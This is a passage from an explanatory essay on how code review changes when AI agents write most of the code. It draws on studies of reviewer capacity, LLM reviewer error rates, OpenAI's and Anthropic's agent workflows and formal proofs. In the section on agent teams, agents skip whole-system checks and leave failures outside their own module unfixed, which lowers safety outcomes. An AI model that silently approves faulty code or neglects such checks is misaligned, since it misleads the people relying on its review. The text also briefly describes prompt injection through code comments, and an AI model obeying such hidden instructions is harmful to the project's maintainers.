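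Depierre's limits are plausible, but they are less restrictive than the example suggests. Developers at the company that He and colleagues studied each opened about 44 pull requests in April 2026, with a median size of 61 lines. If all were that size, each developer's monthly total would be about 2,700 lines, which a reviewer could inspect in seven hours at Depierre's speed. The real total was higher, because some pull requests are far larger than the median. The company's reviewers may also have lacked the willingness to review, as well as the time. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites research in which developers said they would ideally spend only about 7% of their time on review, or under three hours of a 40-hour week.

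The best answer to Depierre is that a team doesn't have to inspect every line equally closely. Houck argues that teams create much of the review burden themselves, and that they should keep changes small, explain them, protect time for review and run automatic checks before asking a person to look. Reviewers can then focus on the changes where a mistake would do the most harm.

Meta's risk score could let reviewers read fewer changes by estimating how likely each one is to cause a production incident. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 10 of 1,000 changes would cause an incident. Reviewers who read only the 100 flagged changes would see six of the ten, so a flagged change is about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. Reviewers would still have to recognise the faults in those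 six, and nobody would review the other four.

Depierre's argument therefore works against promising to review everything properly, but not against selective review. Selective review is difficult because somebody has to judge the risk before reading the code closely. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed deeper scrutiny. A risk score based on past incidents can help only with faults that somebody noticed and recorded, so it may miss faults that silently lose invoices.

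Written rules can have the same gap. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, told Kerner that changes to payment logic, access rules, database structure or shared interfaces should go to an engineer responsible for that area. The shop's deletion function changes none of these, so the rule would not require a review by anyone who knows the billing job.

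## What rules, tests and AI reviewers can take over

Since people cannot carefully read everything that agents write, some researchers and developers argue that teams should stop requiring them to.

### The case against required human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can serve every purpose of review faster and more cheaply than people, from finding defects to spreading knowledge around a team. A human reviewer usually sees a diff, while an agent can also load the complete files, the tests and the history of every changed function. The agent can also repair a fault instead of describing it in a comment.

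Agents commonly write code that people must then review, an arrangement that Monperrus, a researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, calls a dead end. Reviewers see tidy code and passing tests and approve the change because real scrutiny would take too long, so their approval gives little assurance. The review queue also grows whenever agents write faster. Developers at large organisations already spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and as agents find more of the faults, reviewers find fewer per hour. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, where a named person must answer for the decision.

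This argument's claim about human reviewers is well supported, because reviews at the company that He and colleagues studied became thinner as output grew. The evidence that agents can do the job instead is weaker. Monperrus ran no new experiment, and the main studies of AI reviewers he relies on date from 2022 and 2023. He also cites agents' success on more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, but that measures whether agents can write repairs that pass tests. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of such repairs.

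He concedes several risks. An unsure person will usually say so, while a model may silently approve a faulty change. He therefore proposes having several independent AI reviewers, possibly based on different models, and requiring that all of them agree. A reviewer from the same model family as the model that wrote the code may miss the same security flaws, so he would leave security approval to models that specialise in cybersecurity. A hostile contributor could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a comment or a variable name. This attack is called prompt injection, and nobody has a complete defence against it. He answers the objection that agents may not understand a system's architecture by saying that line-by-line review rarely protected architecture and that design documents do it better.

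He leaves to people any change that depends on requirements no agent has seen, and this is one of his exceptions that covers more than it seems to. At the shop, the marketing report on one employee's laptop creates such a requirement. An agent that has never seen the report has no reason to flag the deletion button as an exception, so somebody who knows about the report has to flag it.

Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, has stopped reading code altogether and reaches a similar limit. He admits that this isn't safe but accepts the risk in exchange for speed. He relies on automatic rules and on AI reviewers that use models from several companies. One reviewer sees only the diff, another the whole repository and another only the specification. He still writes the requirements and tries out the finished product himself, because the reviewers can all approve the wrong thing if the specification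 is wrong. For a service that reports live American football scores, he would check whether the scores match the game and whether any passwords leak into the logs. He says he has not fully solved how to keep the requirements accurate at this speed.

### OpenAI's million lines

Of the attempts to work this way that companies have described, OpenAI's is the fullest. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that started with an empty repository in August 2025 and ruled out writing any code by hand. Five months later, the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests and the repository held about a million lines, all written by OpenAI's agent Codex, including the tests, documentation and release tools. Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have taken.

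People could review pull requests but did not have to. Codex reviewed its own changes, asked other agents for reviews and revised the code until all of them approved. At Depierre's rate of 800 lines a day, one person would need 1,250 working days to read a million lines. Three engineers together have about a quarter of that in five months.

Testing the product by hand then became the bottleneck, so the engineers enabled Codex to do more of that too. It could start a separate copy of the application for each change, operate it through a browser and search its logs. Given a bug report, it could record a video of the failure, fix the bug and record a second video of the feature working. People still set priorities, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and judged the results.

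### How a review comment becomes an automatic check

The team also wanted Codex to apply the engineers' taste without an engineer present. The team first put all its guidance into one long instruction file, which took up context window space that Codex needed for the task and the code. The file marked so many rules as important that Codex could not distinguish the ones that mattered. Rules also went out of date and were hard to check with a program.

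The engineers cut the file to about 100 lines and made it a table of contents for a folder of design documents, plans and specifications. Automatic checks now confirm that these documents are current and link to each other, and an agent regularly looks for any that no longer match the code. Lopopolo warns that Codex has no access to information that is only in chat messages or people's heads.

Documents alone did not keep the code consistent. When a review comment or a user's bug report exposed a weakness, the team recorded the lesson in the documents. If that was not enough, it wrote a linter, a program that scans code for patterns that break a rule. The shop could treat its second email function the same way:

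1. A maintainer comments, "Use `notify` for this." The comment corrects one pull request.
2. The team adds a line to the project's documents saying that all email goes through `notify`. This helps every agent that reads the line and follows it.
3. The team adds a linter that rejects any code outside `notify` that contacts the mail provider. Its error message names the function to call, so the agent can correct the code straight away.

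After the third step, the rule works even if everyone has forgotten it. OpenAI's team has a similar rule of preferring shared tools to new helper functions. Its linters also enforce naming conventions, file sizes and the order in which layers of the program may depend on each other.

A linter can enforce only a rule that somebody has thought of and can express as a pattern. Nobody at the shop had complained about lost invoices before the deletion button existed, so there was no comment to turn into a rule. Other judgements, such as whether an abstraction is needed, can't be expressed as a pattern. A model can apply written criteria to some of these, as it does with FrontierCode's rubrics, but maintainers had to write those rubrics for each task.

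Codex also spread weak patterns already in the repository by copying them. The engineers used to spend every Friday clearing up what they called "AI slop". Agents now scan for departures from the team's principles and open small clean-up pull requests, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

Lopopolo says the team does not know how well the architecture of a system written entirely by agents will hold up over years. Five months is too short to tell, since the compiler in Naur's story took about ten years to become useless. The conditions were also favourable, because the product was new, had no old code to work around, and was used by hundreds of OpenAI staff and some outside testers. The team let changes merge with few obstacles because it could correct mistakes with little effort. Mistakes are harder to correct when they cost a customer money or lose data.

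Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, notes that all the measures in OpenAI's account protect the code's internal quality, and finds nothing on how the team verified that the product behaved correctly. She adds that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. She doubts that adding such a harness to an old codebase would always be worthwhile, and compares it to running a code checker for the first time and being overwhelmed by alerts.

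### Sorting changes by risk

Anthropic's Claude Code team applies similar methods to a product with paying customers. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. Before a pull request exists, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the diff in a new conversation. Several agents then search the pull request for bugs, and others vote on each finding. A classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, but changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team tries new features on Anthropic's own staff first and can switch them off quickly.

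From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more pull requests (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Merging faster doesn't seem to have caused a surge of obvious failures. The figures are much weaker evidence about second-order errors, which often don't lead to a revert, and better models may explain part of the improvement.

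The team also says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase (InfoQ: *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code*, 2026). Naur would take that as a warning, although several people who each understand part of the code may still hold a working theory of it between them.

PyTorch, a machine-learning library, now also lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from its maintainers, through a system modelled on Meta's. Like Anthropic's system, it still has people review risky changes, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). In November, Anthropic began selling the approach more widely with a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub, as Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*.

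### How much an AI reviewer's approval is worth

An AI reviewer can fail by accepting wrong code or by rejecting correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) measured both on more than 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a faulty one. Five models read a task and a solution and judged whether the code met the requirement, without running it. In one version of the experiment, the models gave only a verdict, and in another they also had to explain any rejection and propose a fix. The table shows the results for three of the models on one set of tasks.

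| Model | Correct code rejected, verdict only | Correct code rejected, with explanation and fix | Faulty code accepted, verdict only | Faulty code accepted, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |

The models rejected more code when asked for an explanation and a fix, and most of the extra rejections were mistakes. In nearly half of the false rejections that came with an explanation, the stated reason was faulty logic, often without an example of an input that would fail. In another 14%, the reason was a requirement that was not in the task.

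Jin and Chen reduced these errors by running the model's proposed fix alongside the original code. If both passed the tests and gave the same results, the fix was unnecessary and their program overturned the rejection. Across the five models, the average share of correct code rejected on this set of tasks fell from 54.8% to 16.3%. The amount of faulty code accepted rose slightly for four of the models.

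The models Jin and Chen tested are now old, and they judged short functions. In BOBA-Bench, most of the newer reviewers made the opposite mistake and accepted the large majority of wrong implementations, although they could run tests. The kind of fault probably matters, because Jin and Chen mostly used small, planted bugs, while the BOBA-Bench reviewers faced mistakes that the coding agent had failed to catch in its own work. A team therefore can't assume that a reviewer's published error rates will apply to the team's own code.

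A lenient reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a change is right. Suppose, with invented rates, that 5% of changes are wrong and that the reviewer accepts 85% of the wrong ones and 95% of the right ones. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the share of accepted changes that are wrong:

(0.05 × 0.85) / (0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.0425 / 0.945 = 4.5%

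Before the review, 100 of the 2,000 changes (5%) are wrong. The reviewer accepts 85 of these along with 1,805 correct ones, so about 4.5% of the accepted changes are wrong. It rejects 110 changes, of which only 15 are wrong, so a developer who investigates its rejections will find a real mistake about one time in seven. The table compares other checks on the same 2,000 changes.

| Check | Wrong changes accepted | Right changes rejected | Share of accepted changes that are wrong |
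|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 5.0% |
| One lenient reviewer | 85 | 95 | 4.5% |
| Two lenient reviewers that must agree and err independently | 72 | 185 | 4.0% |
| A test that catches half the mistakes and never fails right code | 50 | 0 | 2.6% |

Monperrus proposes requiring two reviewers to agree. This helps a little if they err independently, but if both miss the same mistakes, the second reviewer catches none of the 85 that the first one missed. A single reviewer with the same rate of false rejections would have to accept no more than 18 of the 100 wrong changes to bring the share of wrong changes below 1%.

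### AI reviewers in real projects

Experiments like these don't measure what maintainers do with an AI reviewer's comments. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests by coding agents on GitHub that had received comments but no formal approval or rejection. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 that only review agents had commented on and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on.

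The gap does not show that human review is better, because a project may leave unwanted pull requests to bots, and a good reviewer should sometimes prevent a merge. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that useless comments drove contributors away. They found that in 60% of the abandoned pull requests with only AI comments, at most 30% of the comments raised an important problem. But they did not examine the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as poor. They also cite an earlier study in which developers acted on 60% of human reviewers' comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of those from review agents. This is better evidence that many AI comments are useless, though developers may also ignore a bot's good advice.

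An AI reviewer can also change how much work arrives. In February 2025, GitHub introduced a reviewer built on Copilot. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who started using it with 1,902 who did not. After adopting it, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. Submissions from people rose at first but soon fell below the comparison group's level. Submissions from automated accounts, most of which follow fixed rules and do not use a language model, kept growing.

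Pull requests from people merged slightly faster with the AI reviewer, while those from automated accounts merged more slowly. At any given moment, an average-sized pull request was 15.7% more likely to merge if Copilot had reviewed it, but by the study's formula, the advantage falls to about 8% for one ten times as large. The maintainers chose whether to use the reviewer, and some may have used it because they expected more work, so the reviewer may not have caused all of the increase. Faster merging also doesn't show that the reviewer caught more mistakes.

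### When several agents share the work

Splitting a project among agents can leave nobody checking the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers on the same tasks, with each programmer responsible for one module. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

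With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but about one point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. So a model's safety when working alone is a poor guide to its safety in a team.

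Agents in teams ran the complete program on real data less often, so they found fewer of its failures. When they did see a failure outside their own module, they were less likely to fix it. On the sepsis task, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker on the news task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

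In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document stating the safety requirements, and one programmer became responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file. If the shop used a team, it could make one agent responsible for ensuring that every customer who owes money gets an invoice, whichever module the fault is in. A person would probably still have to state that goal, as Srinivasan and colleagues did in their experiments. They tested only Claude models. The two goals also conflicted, so a lower safety score reflects a different compromise between them as well as less checking.

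### What a machine-checked proof settles

All the checks so far can miss a mistake in code they have examined, but a formal proof can rule out a whole class of mistakes. It shows by logic that a stated property holds for every input in a given range, whereas a test runs the program on one input. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well, because the checker rejects any invalid step and the model has to try again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

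Until recently, such proofs took experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and in the process had found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. People don't have to read them because the checker verifies them.

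The proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each program finishes normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. There are about 10²⁴¹ possible inputs of just 100 bytes, so no amount of testing could establish this. The guarantee holds for a model of one type of processor and operating system, and does not cover uses of a library that the test programs leave out.

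Almost every program should avoid crashing, so Anthropic and Theorem could look for the same property in all 123 libraries. Most business rules apply to one company, and somebody has to state them. The shop's agent could prove that its deletion function removes one customer's row and no others. The proof would be valid, but departing customers would still get no final invoice. If the developer asked for a proof that every customer with unpaid use receives an invoice, the attempt would fail at the billing job and expose the fault. The developer would have to think about unpaid use before asking for that proof.

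### Dividing the work of review

The table sorts the main tasks of review by how far a team can automate them with the tools of late 2026.

| Task | How far a team can automate it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing naming, layout and permitted dependencies | Well | OpenAI's linters check every change |
| Repeating a known check for regressions | Well | Tests do this in seconds, and agents often repair a fault once they know which test failed |
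| Ruling out crashes and memory errors | Well where a proof exists | Claude's proofs cover 239 test programs |
| Finding mistakes in logic | Partly | AI reviewers reject much correct code or accept much wrong code, depending on the test |
| Applying a maintainer's taste | Partly | Linters and rubrics cover what maintainers have written down |
| Tracing effects on other parts of the system | Partly | Claude Opus 4.7 found a known bug when it had the right repositories, but teams of agents often fail to test the whole |
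| Deciding which changes need close reading | Partly | Meta and Anthropic score risk automatically, and Osmani has agents sort his incoming pull requests |
| Deciding what the software should do | Mostly rests on people | OpenAI's engineers and Martin both kept this task |
| Supplying facts that no file records | Rests on people | An agent cannot read a spreadsheet on somebody's laptop |
| Answering for the result | Rests on people | Monperrus keeps a named person for regulated code |

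For the last three rows, unlike the others, the evidence shows only which tasks people have kept, and nobody has measured how well agents would do them. The division of work between people and agents can change, since an agent can already infer about half of the useful requirements that users leave out of a request. But people would still have to answer for the result, because a better model would not change whom the shop's customers or the tax office hold responsible.

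Spreading knowledge around the team is the hardest part of review to assign to people or tools. Monperrus expects agents to write better explanations than a busy colleague would, but an explanation helps only if somebody reads it. Martin considers the loss of this shared knowledge a real drawback of giving up review and says teams have to replace it deliberately. The loss also affects the automatic checks, because many of OpenAI's rules began as comments from engineers who had read the code and disliked something in it. If nobody reads the code, new rules have to come from agents' findings and users' bug reports, and users are unlikely to report some bugs, such as an invoice that never arrives.
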